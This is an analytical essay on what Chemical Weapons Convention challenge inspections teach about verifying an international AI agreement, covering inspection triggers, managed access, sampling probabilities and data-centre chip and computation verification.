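Congress went much further than requiring warrants. The act that put the treaty into American law, passed in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill, lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security interests. Another provision keeps samples from leaving the country for analysis. A third reduced the number of chemical plants that had to declare themselves. American officials and the chemical industry had informally agreed with other governments that a mixture containing less than 30% of a listed chemical would count as low concentration, which could exempt a plant from declaring it. The act raised the figure to 80%. Smithson says the industry had not asked Congress to reduce monitoring. Similarly, satisfying AI companies may not be enough to satisfy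 a legislature.

The refusal clause leaves the decision to the president, who heads the government under suspicion, whereas the warrant rule leaves it to a judge who applies a known test and has no stake in the result. The president's test is also very easy to meet, since almost any foreign visit to a military site "may" threaten security.

Some Clinton administration officials defended the clause as standard wording that would protect the country against frivolous requests, while others said it was harmless because no president would ever use it. Smithson rejects both defences, arguing that the treaty already had safeguards against abuse and that the clause cancelled the duty to accept an inspection at any American site. She quotes Senator Pete Domenici, who said that a clause nobody meant to use "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

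The second defence has turned out to be literally true, as no president has had an inspection request to refuse. But that is little evidence of whether the clause did harm, because a government considering a challenge inspection in the United States would know that the president could refuse it, and might not bother to ask.

### What other states copied

Smithson's evidence of imitation comes from the treaty's first two years and concerns how American officials treated inspectors checking the chemical weapons stockpile. The inspectors wanted to tag enough munitions to keep track of them and to sample some of the contents. American officials first offered two tags per storage building, then settled on three, even for buildings that held two different chemical agents, where Smithson thinks at least six were necessary. They also refused to let the inspectors weigh bulk containers, citing safety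 but privately admitting that weighing would expose errors in the American declaration.

Other governments could watch all this because the United States had the only destruction programme operating at the time. Russia and South Korea later repeated the American reasons for limiting tagging and sampling almost word for word. India objected to weighing equipment. Smithson concedes that India may have learned of the American position in some other way, but India sat on the Executive Council and had seen the agreement that recorded that position. Two more countries told the OPCW's head that they would copy the ban on exporting samples.

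The Russian and South Korean wording is fairly strong evidence, since two governments are unlikely to have arrived at the same sentences by chance. But much of the account rests on interviews with people Smithson does not name, and it does not show how these governments would have behaved without the American example. Germany, France and Japan pushed for a restriction of their own, the right to copy inspectors' notebooks, so states could seek limits on inspections without following the United States. The American precedent probably gave reluctant governments a respectable excuse and made it hard for the United States to complain.

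Smithson predicted that other states would copy the refusal clause, but she documents none that had done so. She does document a reaction when the United States failed to declare its chemical industry on time. Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until it did. In a US–China agreement on AI, each government would follow the other's practice at least as closely, and if one wrote itself an exemption, the other would soon adopt the same one.

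### A right that nobody has used

In July 2025 the OPCW confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection, or the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use, since the treaty entered into force in 1997. Governments had instead requested missions that the OPCW arranged case by case, in countries including Ukraine, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. A country that asks for help after a poisoning on its own soil wants the inspectors there, so such missions do not show whether an unwilling host would let them in.

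The pattern seems to have continued through 2026. In March, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used a milder procedure in the same article of the treaty, which lets a member ask for clarification of a worrying situation. The whole exchange was in writing, with Russia answering eight days later and France sending a further letter in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

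Sudan is the more revealing case. In September 2026 the Washington Post described documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites where the Sudanese army had allegedly made or tested them. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), the experts the Post consulted found the material credible but said that only access to the sites and witnesses could settle the matter. Sudan denies the allegations. The drafters of the challenge inspection had undeclared stockpiles at identifiable sites in mind. Yet on 23 November the OPCW's head told members only that some of them had requested clarification and that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). News coverage up to the end of November mentioned no challenge inspection.

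Tucker names three considerations that affect any request for an inspection: fear that the accused state will demand one in return, the need to protect intelligence sources, and politics. Fear of a return inspection probably mattered to the United States, whose military had resisted challenge inspections in 1991. It explains less about the many members with few military secrets, although those members also tend to gather little intelligence of their own.

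Protecting sources is a good reason to keep quiet about a tip from an agent inside a weapons plant. It is a weaker reason in the case of Sudan, where newspapers had reported much of the evidence, though governments may have more that they don't want to reveal.

Requesting a challenge inspection is politically risky partly because of the procedure's reputation. In January 2002 John Bolton, then a senior American arms control official, complained that some members treated such an inspection as an abuse of power. Long disuse makes this worse, since the first request in decades would look like an extraordinary accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the disuse more narrowly, arguing that states do not challenge a violator backed by a great power. This is plausible, but it can't explain every case in 29 years. The problem would be worse for AI, because the most likely suspects would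 be the great powers themselves.

Governments may also doubt that an inspection would prove anything, because a team has only 84 hours. If the team found nothing, the suspected state could present the result as proof of innocence, and the accuser would lose credibility.

The most favourable explanation for the procedure's non-use is that the threat of inspection has deterred violations, though non-use alone can neither confirm nor refute this. Deterrence has not been complete, since Syria kept undeclared munitions after joining the treaty. The United States also still believes that Iran has a chemical weapons programme, according to *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, a November 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post. It would not keep making this accusation if it thought deterrence had worked, and it could have requested an inspection to test it.

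Political damage and the poor odds of proving a violation seem the best explanations for governments' reluctance to request inspections. The main evidence is Sudan. Few governments have reason to fear that Sudan would request an inspection of them in return, and much of the evidence against it is public, yet they chose the procedure that commits them to least. This judgement is provisional because the evidence is recent, Sudan is at war, and a request could still come.

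### Ways to start an AI inspection

Allowing any state to request an inspection needs no new institution and lets a government act on information that it cannot share widely. This rule would suit AI somewhat better than chemistry in one respect, because a government can point to the heat or power use of a very large data centre without exposing an informant. Evidence about what the chips are computing would more often come from insiders or hacked networks, so citing it could expose the source. The CWC's record suggests that the right to request inspections would fail because states would not use it. The sign of this would be a growing number of public accusations without matching requests for inspection.

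An annual quota of inspections could make requesting one less politically damaging. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gave each side a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year at listed sites, starting at twenty. If the United States and China each had, say, six a year and lost any they did not use, requests would be routine. The quota would have to cover undeclared sites too, because otherwise a government that suspected a hidden data centre would still have to make an accusation to have it inspected.

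**Decision by a technical body.** The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) states that the Secretariat, the organisation's staff, "cannot initiate any investigation" and that only states can take decisive action. An AI agency with the power to order inspections could compare records from many countries and send a team without any government having to accuse another. Its findings would also be harder to dismiss as propaganda.

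Such a body would still depend on its members for money, and could become reluctant to offend the largest of them. The United States was due to pay the OPCW $17 million for 2026, about a fifth of the annual budget, but had paid only roughly 20% of that sum by mid-November, The Jerusalem Post reports. The unpaid part is about 15% of the organisation's budget. An AI agency would also have to pay for scarce skills. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 or more.

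If the agency became timid, it would have serious discrepancies on file that had led to no visit, particularly in the countries that paid most. Members could see this only if the agency had to report each discrepancy and its response, with the confidential details removed. Treaties between two states offer little precedent for such an agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that states in bilateral treaties used their own inspectors 95% of the time.

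**Automatic triggers.** The same researchers, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, propose a monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud service use and voluntary reports from operators. If the data for a site did not fit its declared use, this would automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to make an accusation. States could also request inspections, and the largest sites would receive routine visits.

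The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the network checks 500 sites every month and wrongly flags 1% of them each time, producing 60 false alarms a year. If there is one real violation a year and the network has an 80% chance of detecting it, only about one alarm in 76 is genuine. Making the system less sensitive might cut the false alarms to six a year, but it might also reduce the chance of detecting the violation to 50%. These figures are invented, and nobody has yet measured the real ones. Hosts that receive dozens of pointless visits will demand that someone review each alarm first, and that person will face the pressures that the automatic rule was meant to avoid.

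A violator could also stay below the trigger by dividing a training run among several sites, or stop sending voluntary reports. The agreement should therefore treat missing data as an alarm. Inspection results would quickly show too many false alarms, as well as any attempt to reduce them by raising the threshold. Missed violations would be harder to detect, because a monitoring network that overlooks cheating produces the same record as one with no cheating to find. The network's operators would have to test it by running unusual workloads at cooperating sites without telling the analysts.

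Routine inspections have the best record in chemical weapons verification. Smithson reports that the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries by mid-June 1999, including 120 at commercial plants. Routine inspections imply no accusation, and they fit American law. But they cover only declared sites, and even there they can easily miss a short violation. If inspectors visit a tenth of the sites each year, on random dates, and a forbidden training run lasts three months, they have a 2.5% chance of visiting the right site during the run. Routine inspections therefore depend on records that survive after the run has ended.

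It also depends on steady funding. In July 2026 the OPCW's financial advisers warned that the organisation might have to cancel or postpone inspections around the world, and by October it had used up its emergency reserve. Missed inspections are easy to spot because anyone can compare the visits planned with the visits made, but that comparison would not reveal a hidden site.

The argument for writing a national veto into the agreement is that a powerful state will refuse an inspection in an extreme case, regardless of what it has signed, and that legislatures may not ratify the agreement without a veto. An open veto with conditions would be better than an exemption that a parliament adds later. The agreement could limit each state to one refusal a year, require the head of government to sign the refusal, and make the state offer other evidence within a fixed number of days. It could also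 let the other parties suspend a matching obligation of their own if that evidence did not satisfy them.

Even so, a cheating government would save its veto for the site where it was cheating. Frequent refusals would plainly show that the inspection system was failing. An unused veto would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that governments were acting in good faith or that they had stopped requesting inspections.

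A first agreement should rely mainly on scheduled visits to declared sites, and give each side a quota of inspection requests that it is expected to use. Automatic triggers should at first only prompt the two governments to question each other, and should lead to inspections only once trials have shown how often the triggers are wrong. If the agreement later grows to include many countries, a technical body could decide when to inspect, and only a three-quarters vote could block an inspection, as under the CWC.

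The parties should also see each other's domestic laws before the agreement binds them. President Clinton signed the American act about eighteen months after the CWC entered into force, so other members had already opened their sites when they learned what the United States would refuse. An AI agreement could be written to take effect only after each state had passed its law on inspections and given the others time to read it.

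## Managing access on site

Once a challenge inspection goes ahead, the inspectors and the host have to agree which buildings the team may enter, how soon, and what staff may cover beforehand. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the rules and an hour-by-hour timetable for these negotiations. Inspectors have followed the rules only in exercises, so the evidence on how they work comes from trials, legal commentary and a fictional case that 28 experts debated in Washington in 2002.

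### From notice to entry

The state requesting an inspection can at first tell the OPCW only the size and type of the site, and withhold the location until the OPCW has to pass it to the host, at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. An early leak then does less damage. But participants in Tucker's 2002 workshop pointed out that a government breaking the treaty already knows which site it has to clean up.

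The requesting state also draws a line on a map around the area it wants the team to inspect. This requested perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty explains that a host has to let inspectors inside the perimeter but may keep them out of particular buildings. Without these rules, a state could draw its line along the walls of one building and might then claim a right to enter it.

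The host has 24 hours after the team arrives in the country to accept this perimeter or propose another. The alternative must include the whole of the requested area and should stay close to it. If the inspectors object, the host must still take them to its proposed perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, and the two sides can negotiate there for another 72 hours. If they still disagree after that, the host's perimeter becomes final.

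The U.S. government reads "should" as leaving the host free to draw the perimeter anywhere, provided it encloses the requested area. American officials can therefore put it on public land, where the presence of foreign inspectors raises fewer constitutional problems. Workshop participants saw that a host could misuse this freedom, because a larger perimeter can keep inspectors far from a sensitive building while they wait and gives staff more places to hide whatever they take out of it. Moving the perimeter out by one kilometre on every side of a square site one kilometre wide makes the area nine times as large. The inspectors can reject the larger perimeter, but they may then lose three days arguing about it.

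The table shows the latest lawful times for an undeclared site, if the host gets the minimum notice.

| Hours after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 24 | The host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The host must have accepted the perimeter or proposed another |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and take over the watch on the exits |
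| 120 | The host must let them in |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The longest lawful delay is therefore 12 + 108 = 120 hours, or five days, before an inspection of up to 84 hours. Some declared chemical plants get 123 hours' warning of a routine visit, so the suspected site may have almost as long to prepare. Longer notice or travel problems would add to the total, because the 108 hours start only when the team arrives. Commercial flights may not have enough seats for a large team. At the end of May 2025, only 94 of the 193 members had given the OPCW a standing clearance for chartered aircraft or told it how to get clearance quickly.

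Whether a host may always use the full 108 hours is disputed. The treaty requires access "as soon as possible" and makes 108 hours the outer limit, but Tucker reports that the US Defense Department considered the whole period an absolute right. In the workshop's fictional inspection of a state-owned chemical complex, the host agrees a perimeter 28 hours after the advance party lands and finishes its briefing at hour 36, but keeps the thirty inspectors outside until hour 108. An AI agreement could prevent this by tying each waiting period to a task, such as covering equipment, and ending the wait once the host has finished the task.

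Inspectors can enter declared sites much sooner. The host must let a challenge team into most declared sites within 27 hours of its arrival, which can be as little as 39 hours after notice. Some sites also have a facility agreement that settles in advance where inspectors may go and what they may do, and the host may not impede them within its terms. Much of the five-day delay is thus time for negotiations that the parties could have held earlier. Governments that declare large AI sites should negotiate an access plan for each one before any suspicion arises.

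The harm a delay does depends on how long the evidence lasts. *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, by the international lawyer Masahiko Asada, cites experts who thought that modern equipment would find traces of a chemical agent in the vessel where it was made, even after extensive cleaning. If they are right, a five-day delay matters less than whether inspectors can reach the vessel. Computer records can be much easier to erase, so negotiators of an AI agreement cannot assume that the same delay would be safe.

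### Watching the exits

The host must start recording the vehicles that leave the requested area no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. Nobody has to record these departures during the first 24 hours after notice, and for up to 24 hours after that, the host's record may be the only one.

Asada calls this self-monitoring "utterly meaningless" if the host wants to conceal a violation, and Tucker reports that the OPCW gave it no credibility either. The U.S. government was more hopeful, arguing that recording the traffic might discourage people from removing evidence, particularly at private plants that the government does not control. That would help if a company had broken the rules without its government's knowledge, but a host government that is cheating can leave a lorry out of the log. A better option under Part X is for the host to take a few inspectors to the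 site early and let them keep the log themselves. An AI agreement could make that compulsory.

Once they reach the perimeter, inspectors can photograph and log the traffic at every exit and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may inspect departing lorries, though the host can negotiate how much of the load they see. People and their personal cars are exempt, and the United States interprets "personal" vehicles to include small trucks and recreational vehicles that individuals own. American negotiators also insisted that the treaty refer to "vehicular traffic", so that inspectors would have no right to check every vehicle.

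During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles drove out at once when the shifts changed. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This was sensible when looking for tonnes of a chemical, although the workshop noted that staff could still have driven away with incriminating documents. Letting smaller vehicles leave unchecked would be riskier in an AI inspection. Watching the gates might show that nobody had removed thousands of chips, but an employee could still carry out a model's weights on a pocket-sized storage device.

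### What the host may hide and what it owes

Before the inspectors go in, the host gives them a briefing of up to three hours and a scale map showing every structure. The host can point out what it considers sensitive, and the inspectors then write a first plan of where they want to go. A good briefing also explains anything that might look suspicious, such as large containers of chlorine. According to Tucker, chemical companies gave some of the best briefings during routine visits, while some of the worst came in exercises at American military sites, where the hosts tended to reveal as little as they could.

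The 84 hours allowed for the inspection run day and night. The team needs four to six hours to set up its laboratory, and the OPCW estimated that the team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples in the whole inspection. If an argument about one door holds up the team for 12 hours, the team loses a seventh of its time.

Part X lists measures that a host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The right-hand column below gives suggestions for how the host could make up for each one. Most come from the treaty, the British trials or the workshop.

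| What the host may do | What could make up for it |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Show the purchase orders or production records that bear on the accusation |
| Cover equipment, stores and displays | Lift part of the cover, or let inspectors X-ray the object |
| Log off computers and turn off data displays | Provide the relevant records in another form |
| Restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present | Run a full analysis while the host watches |
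| Let inspectors choose only a share of the buildings or rooms | Let them look into the others from the doorway |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors | Let the team choose who goes in |

The list is not exhaustive. The treaty does not define a "sensitive installation", and the U.S. government notes that a host can interpret the term broadly. The host needs a legitimate reason for its secrecy but does not have to state it. The U.S. government also stresses that the host must try to show its compliance in other ways but does not have to succeed. A government could therefore cover an object, fail to convince anyone that it was harmless, and still comply with the treaty.

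The sources disagree about who decides when the host and the inspectors want different things. On the American reading, the host must agree to every activity inside the perimeter, including interviews, photographs and samples. According to Tucker's summary of the workshop, the host can use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors agree to it. If both are right, each side has a veto, and a disagreement blocks access. The wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention favours the host, because it gives the host a right to take protective measures but gives the inspectors only a right to negotiate access, with no way to impose it. An AI agreement should specify what happens when the host and the inspectors cannot agree. For example, it might allow one inspector to look at the room from its entrance if the two sides have not agreed within four hours.

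Inspectors need negotiating skills as well as technical knowledge, because so much depends on bargaining. In April 2025, 18 OPCW inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation that used role-play. The workshop found other gaps in the organisation's skills. The OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, and in an exercise in Brazil, inspectors who spoke Spanish but no Portuguese understood only about three-quarters of what they heard.

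The requesting state's observer can cause a different kind of trouble. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of secrets to collect. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. A host may refuse an observer, but the inspectors must then record the refusal. In an inspection between the United States and China, the observer would be a rival's official, so the two governments should agree beforehand what the observer may see.

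The inspectors must send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their offices, a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection, and the final version within 30. They may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The host can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential details from the final report, but the preliminary report reaches the requesting state before the host can do this, so the OPCW's staff have to catch any secrets in it themselves. For AI, it would be safer to give the host a fixed number of hours to check even a preliminary report for secrets, while leaving the findings to the inspectors.

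The most useful part of the inspection report may be its assessment of how much access inspectors had. The workshop's participants thought that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a room holding filled chemical munitions, because refusing entry would do less political damage than being caught. A report that finds no violation but records that inspectors were kept out of a room is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance than one that records full access.

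### Random selective access

When the British tried random selective access, inspectors could choose a fifth of the bunkers at a nuclear weapons store and up to eight of about forty zones in a weapons building. Some zone boundaries did not follow the building's walls. The hosts divided some very sensitive zones again and let inspectors choose among the parts.

Cooper overstated what this free choice could rule out. If one forbidden item is in one of forty zones and the inspectors open eight, they have only a 20% chance of finding it.

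A larger violation is easier to find. Suppose there are N zones, the inspectors open n of them, and k forbidden items lie in k different zones. The chance of finding at least one item is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five items, it is simpler to multiply the chances that each one is in a closed zone. Thirty-two of the forty zones stay closed, so the chance that the first item is in one is 32/40. If it is, the chance that the second is too is 31/39, and so on. The probability that all five are in closed zones is 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36, or about 31%, so the inspectors find at least one with a probability of about 69%.

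| Zones with a forbidden item | Chance of finding one, 8 of 40 opened | Chance of finding one, 20 of 40 opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 76% |
| 5 | 69% | 98% |
| 10 | 92% | over 99.9% |

The inspectors would have to open 36 of the 40 zones to have a 90% chance of finding a single item, which would protect few of the host's secrets. If there were five items in separate zones, opening 14 would give the same chance of finding at least one. Random selective access therefore works best against a violation that must take up a lot of space, such as a stockpile spread over many bunkers.

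These figures also assume that nobody moves an item after the inspectors have chosen, which is why the British checked what staff carried out of the bunkers. They assume too that the zones cover the whole building, which is hard to confirm when the host has drawn them and they do not follow the walls.

The inspectors must also recognise what they see. If they had only a 50% chance of recognising each item they saw, their chance of finding a single item would fall from 20% to 10%, and their chance of finding at least one of five from 69% to about 42%. The British limit on the size of covered objects reduced this problem. Cooper adds that portable instruments, which the inspectors did not yet have, could later have shown that the covered weapons carried no chemicals.

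Dividing the zones again further reduces the inspectors' chance of finding a small item. If they may enter only a fifth of the zones, and only a fifth of each of those, the chance is 4%.

Cooper reasons partly from the host's behaviour, since a government with something to hide would be taking a risk by letting inspectors choose zones freely. But a government with one hidden item might prefer that risk to refusing entry. Inspectors would certainly report a refusal, whereas if they could choose only eight of forty zones, the government would have an 80% chance of a clean result.

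The inspectors should also be careful about how much a clean result reassures them. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the building holds one forbidden item or none. If they find nothing in eight zones, they should lower their estimate of a violation only from 50% to about 44%. If any violation would have to occupy five zones, the same result should lower it to about 23%.

### Five rooms out of fifteen

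The workshop's fictional case includes a poor use of the same method. The inspectors want to enter a research laboratory that does confidential work for the government. The host lets them enter only five of its fifteen rooms, picked at random by room number. All five are empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it, but the host refuses because its number was not among the five drawn.

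Some participants thought this was probably the wrong place for random selection, which works best when the buildings or rooms look alike and serve the same purpose, as storage bunkers do. The rooms in a laboratory differ, and an experienced inspector can use those differences to decide where to look. Drawing numbers ignores those differences and leaves a one-in-three chance of entering any particular room, however suspicious it may be.

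Several participants preferred an "informed" selection, in which the inspectors would first walk through the whole building with the doors open, then choose five rooms to examine closely. If the walk showed that nine of the fifteen rooms were ordinary offices, the team could choose its five from the remaining six, and its chance of entering the right one would rise from 33% to 83%. This assumes that the host has not used the preceding days to make a suspicious room look like an office. The walk also reveals the layout of the building, which may itself be secret. Informed selection would suit an AI developer's offices better than random selection, because one room might hold test results and the next a payroll department.

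John Walker concluded from the British trials that a host can offer some form of access to any building. The evidence for this is good, because the British tested it on buildings that held nuclear weapons. But "some form of access" may mean one inspector looking in from a doorway. In the fictional case, the inspectors got some access to every structure in the complex and still left with questions they could not resolve. Limited entry meets the first requirement of an inspection, but the inspectors still have to ask whether they could have found a violation from where they stood.

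### A checklist for an access offer

An inspector, or a government advising one, can put these questions to any offer of managed access:

- Who watched the exits between the notice and the inspectors' arrival at the site? If only the host did, assume that anything small enough to carry may have gone.
- What is the host doing with each hour of delay? Time to cover a named piece of equipment is reasonable, but the delay should end when the job does.
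- Has the host enlarged the perimeter? The inspectors should ask why, and whether they can still see the buildings under suspicion.
- How many separate places would the violation need? If it would fit in one room, the share of rooms the inspectors enter is also their best chance of finding it.
- Are the rooms alike? If they are not, the inspectors should walk through the building before they choose.
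- Who drew the zones? The inspectors need a floor plan to check that the zones cover the whole building.
- Could anyone move something after the inspectors chose? Unless someone independent checks what staff carry out, the calculated odds do not hold.
- Could the forbidden object, or the evidence of it, fit under a cover? If so, the host should lift part of the cover or allow an instrument to examine what is underneath.
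- For each thing it hides, has the host offered evidence that bears on the accusation? A tour of other buildings does not count.
- What happens if the two sides cannot agree? There should be a minimum form of access that applies automatically, and the inspectors should be free to report everything they asked for and did not get.

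## Inspecting data centres

In a data centre inspection, the host declares what is in the building and what its computers have been doing, and the inspectors look for anything that does not match the declaration. Three research groups have described how this could work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, relies on monitoring devices inside the data centre and a second data centre on neutral ground where both sides check the records. The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* begins with inspectors counting chips.

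The three groups are not fully independent. Aaron Scher co-wrote the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford and RAND reports. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

### Declaring the site

The RAND paper proposes requiring declarations from any organisation that owns or uses thousands of high-end AI chips. The parties could set the threshold much higher, because leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Owners would declare how many chips they have and where, and users would declare what they ran on them.

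Inspectors also need to know how much electricity the site can draw and which data lines leave it, since either could show that the declared chip count is wrong. Suppose a host declares chips that need 60 megawatts, including cooling, at a site with a 100-megawatt supply. The spare 40 megawatts may be for a planned extension, but the host should be able to show the plans.

Customers' names add nothing to these checks. The host can give each customer a code number and use it in every record.

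Getting states to disclose where their chips are is harder. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that see their chips as part of their military strength to resist revealing all the chips' locations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as a smaller problem, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The comparison is persuasive for large commercial sites, which a rival's satellites would probably find anyway, but less so for small military clusters whose safety depends on their location staying secret.

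A host could declare its most sensitive sites without immediately revealing them. It would calculate a short code from each entry in its list and hand over only the codes. When it later revealed an entry, the other side could recalculate the code to check that the host hadn't altered the entry. Harack and colleagues call this cryptographic escrow, and suggest that the parties could gradually shorten the delay before disclosure. They also warn that the host could lie in entries nobody opens, so the other side should be able to pick some at random for early disclosure.

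Hosts can best protect their secrets by deciding where to put their chips before they write any declaration. Harack and colleagues advise states not to place AI chips near advanced weapons or other equipment that a visitor could learn from by looking. A host could likewise put secret computing in a separate building with its own power supply and data lines. Inspectors could then examine the commercial building thoroughly and confirm that no cable links it to the secret one, without entering the secret building. The secret building would still need its own rules, because otherwise the host could move forbidden work there.

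### Counting the chips

AI chips sit in tall cabinets called racks. One rack-sized NVIDIA machine holds 72 chips, so a site with 1,000 of these machines would hold 72,000. If two inspectors needed half an hour per rack, they would take 500 hours to check every rack and 25 hours to check 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes a register of chips and their owners, which inspectors would compare with a random sample. MIRI's *Summary* of that report, published in March 2026, likens these visits to inspections under the START nuclear weapons treaty and estimates that they could begin almost immediately with current technology.

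During the count, the host can cover customers' names on the racks and turn off nearby screens, but it has to leave the serial numbers visible. It can also lead the team along a fixed route, provided the route passes every rack the team might choose and the team chooses only after it arrives. If the inspectors need photographs, the host's staff could take them, and both sides could review the pictures before any left the building.

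Harack and colleagues think a walk through a data centre reveals very little, because inspectors using only their senses would mainly perceive the layout, equipment and cabling, which they have come to check. This is probably right about military secrets, but a company may still consider the way it connects thousands of chips valuable, and covering the cables would defeat the inspection. The host could instead lend the inspectors a wiring plan to compare with the racks and return before they leave.

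Even a correct count of chips goes out of date as soon as someone moves one, so MIRI's report also proposes cameras pointed at the chips and controls at the exits. It also suggests gathering each country's chips in fewer buildings, where companies would continue to own and use them. The host country would then have to open fewer sites to foreign inspectors, but it would lose more if one of them were a spy.

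### Looking for tampering and hidden connections

Inspectors also need to know that nobody has altered the machines and that the host has declared every room and data line. Hidden rooms are easiest to look for during construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks the design of nuclear facilities in this way, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the same for data centres. An early visit also reveals less of the host's confidential information, because no customer has moved in yet.

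Once the site is running, seals and cameras can show whether someone has opened a machine. According to Harack and colleagues, most such measures have no effect on the host's security. Repairs are harder to monitor, because AI chips often fail. An inspector would have to watch each repair or check the machine afterwards, so a busy site could need inspectors nearly every day. To avoid this, the host could install spare chips and do its repairs in one supervised session a week.

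Undeclared connections matter because chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes preventing large training runs by limiting this exchange, which does not require looking at any code. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text going into and out of a finished model, but not the updates that groups of chips would have to exchange to train a large model together.

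Inspectors would only have to check the cables and network equipment, so the host's programs and data would stay private. But the host would give up the freedom to use those chips for large-scale training. The parties would also have to lower the limit on communication as developers learned to train models with less of it.

### Checking what the chips have done

Inspectors at a chemical plant can get an idea from the pipework of what the plant can make, and may find traces in its vessels of what it made recently. In a data centre, they would learn almost nothing about a server's computation by looking at it, because a server training a forbidden model looks just like one forecasting the weather. Harack and colleagues report that even detailed power readings cannot yet reliably distinguish one kind of work from another.

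The researchers propose creating a record that the host cannot change later, then repeating parts of the work to check whether the host described it truthfully. The steps below combine the Oxford group's monitoring scheme with the re-running of samples that the RAND and MIRI papers describe.

1. Both sides examine simple monitoring devices and install them where data enters and leaves each group of chips.
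2. The host keeps a full copy of the data that passes through. From each piece of data, the device calculates a commitment, a short string of characters, and sends only that string to the other side. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the data, and any change to the data would produce a different string.
3. The host declares what it ran, including the program, the training data and versions of the model that it saved along the way.
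4. The other side chooses parts of the record at random.
5. The host sends those parts, encrypted, to a data centre that both sides have verified. A program there recalculates the strings. If they match, the host has supplied the original data.
6. The program repeats a piece of the declared computation and compares the results.
7. Both sides learn whether the results agree, and the data centre deletes the data.

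The two sides also add up the computing time. In a 30-day month, 72,000 chips provide 51.84 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 97% of that, the remaining 3% equals 2,160 chips working all month. Some of the gap will be idle time and breakdowns, but the two sides have to decide how large a gap they can accept. The RAND paper warns that estimates based on power meters and similar sensors are imprecise, so they suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

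A commitment proves that the host has not changed a record, but not that the record is complete. Data that travels along an undeclared cable never reaches the device, so inspectors have to check the wiring first. Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to record all the traffic between chips in the same group, because the volume may be enormous. They would therefore place the devices at the edge of each group.

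Re-running the work has a different weakness, because the same program can give slightly different results even when the host is honest. The check therefore has to allow for small differences. The RAND paper acknowledges that a host might invent results it never computed, and lists designing tests to detect this as an open research problem.

Harack and colleagues say that their scheme cannot by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This is a serious gap because much commercial AI now uses such tools.

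### What a sample can find

Suppose a host is misusing 20 of a site's 1,000 racks and inspectors examine 50. By the same calculation as for the forty zones in the British trials, the chance that the sample includes at least one misused rack is about 64%. If the violation is missing chips, the chance of detecting it is close to 64%, because an inspector who opens an empty rack will notice. If the violation is a forbidden computation, the chance is 64% multiplied by the chance that the inspectors' check recognises it.

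| Racks examined | Sample includes a misused rack | Misuse found, if the check works half the time | Misuse found, if it works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 32% | 58% |
| 100 | 88% | 44% | 79% |
| 200 | 99% | 49% | 89% |

Doubling the sample from 50 racks to 100 raises the chance of finding misuse from 32% to 44%. Keeping the sample at 50 racks but improving the check's reliability from 50% to 90% raises the chance to 58%. Spending money on better checks may therefore provide more assurance than spending it on wider access, and a host should find better checks easier to accept, as long as they need no additional data.

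The table assumes that a disguise that works on one rack works on all of them. If the check instead had an independent 50% chance of detecting misuse on each misused rack, examining 50 racks would find misuse about 40% of the time, because some samples would include several misused racks.

The violation in this example is small. Twenty of the racks described above would hold 1,440 chips, slightly fewer than the thousands that the RAND paper aims to detect. A forbidden job that used 100 racks would almost certainly show up in a sample of 50.

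Inspectors should draw the sample from past records rather than from the jobs running when they arrive, because an operator can move a running job to another rack before an inspector can cross the hall. Once the other side holds the commitments to those records, the host can no longer move last month's work.

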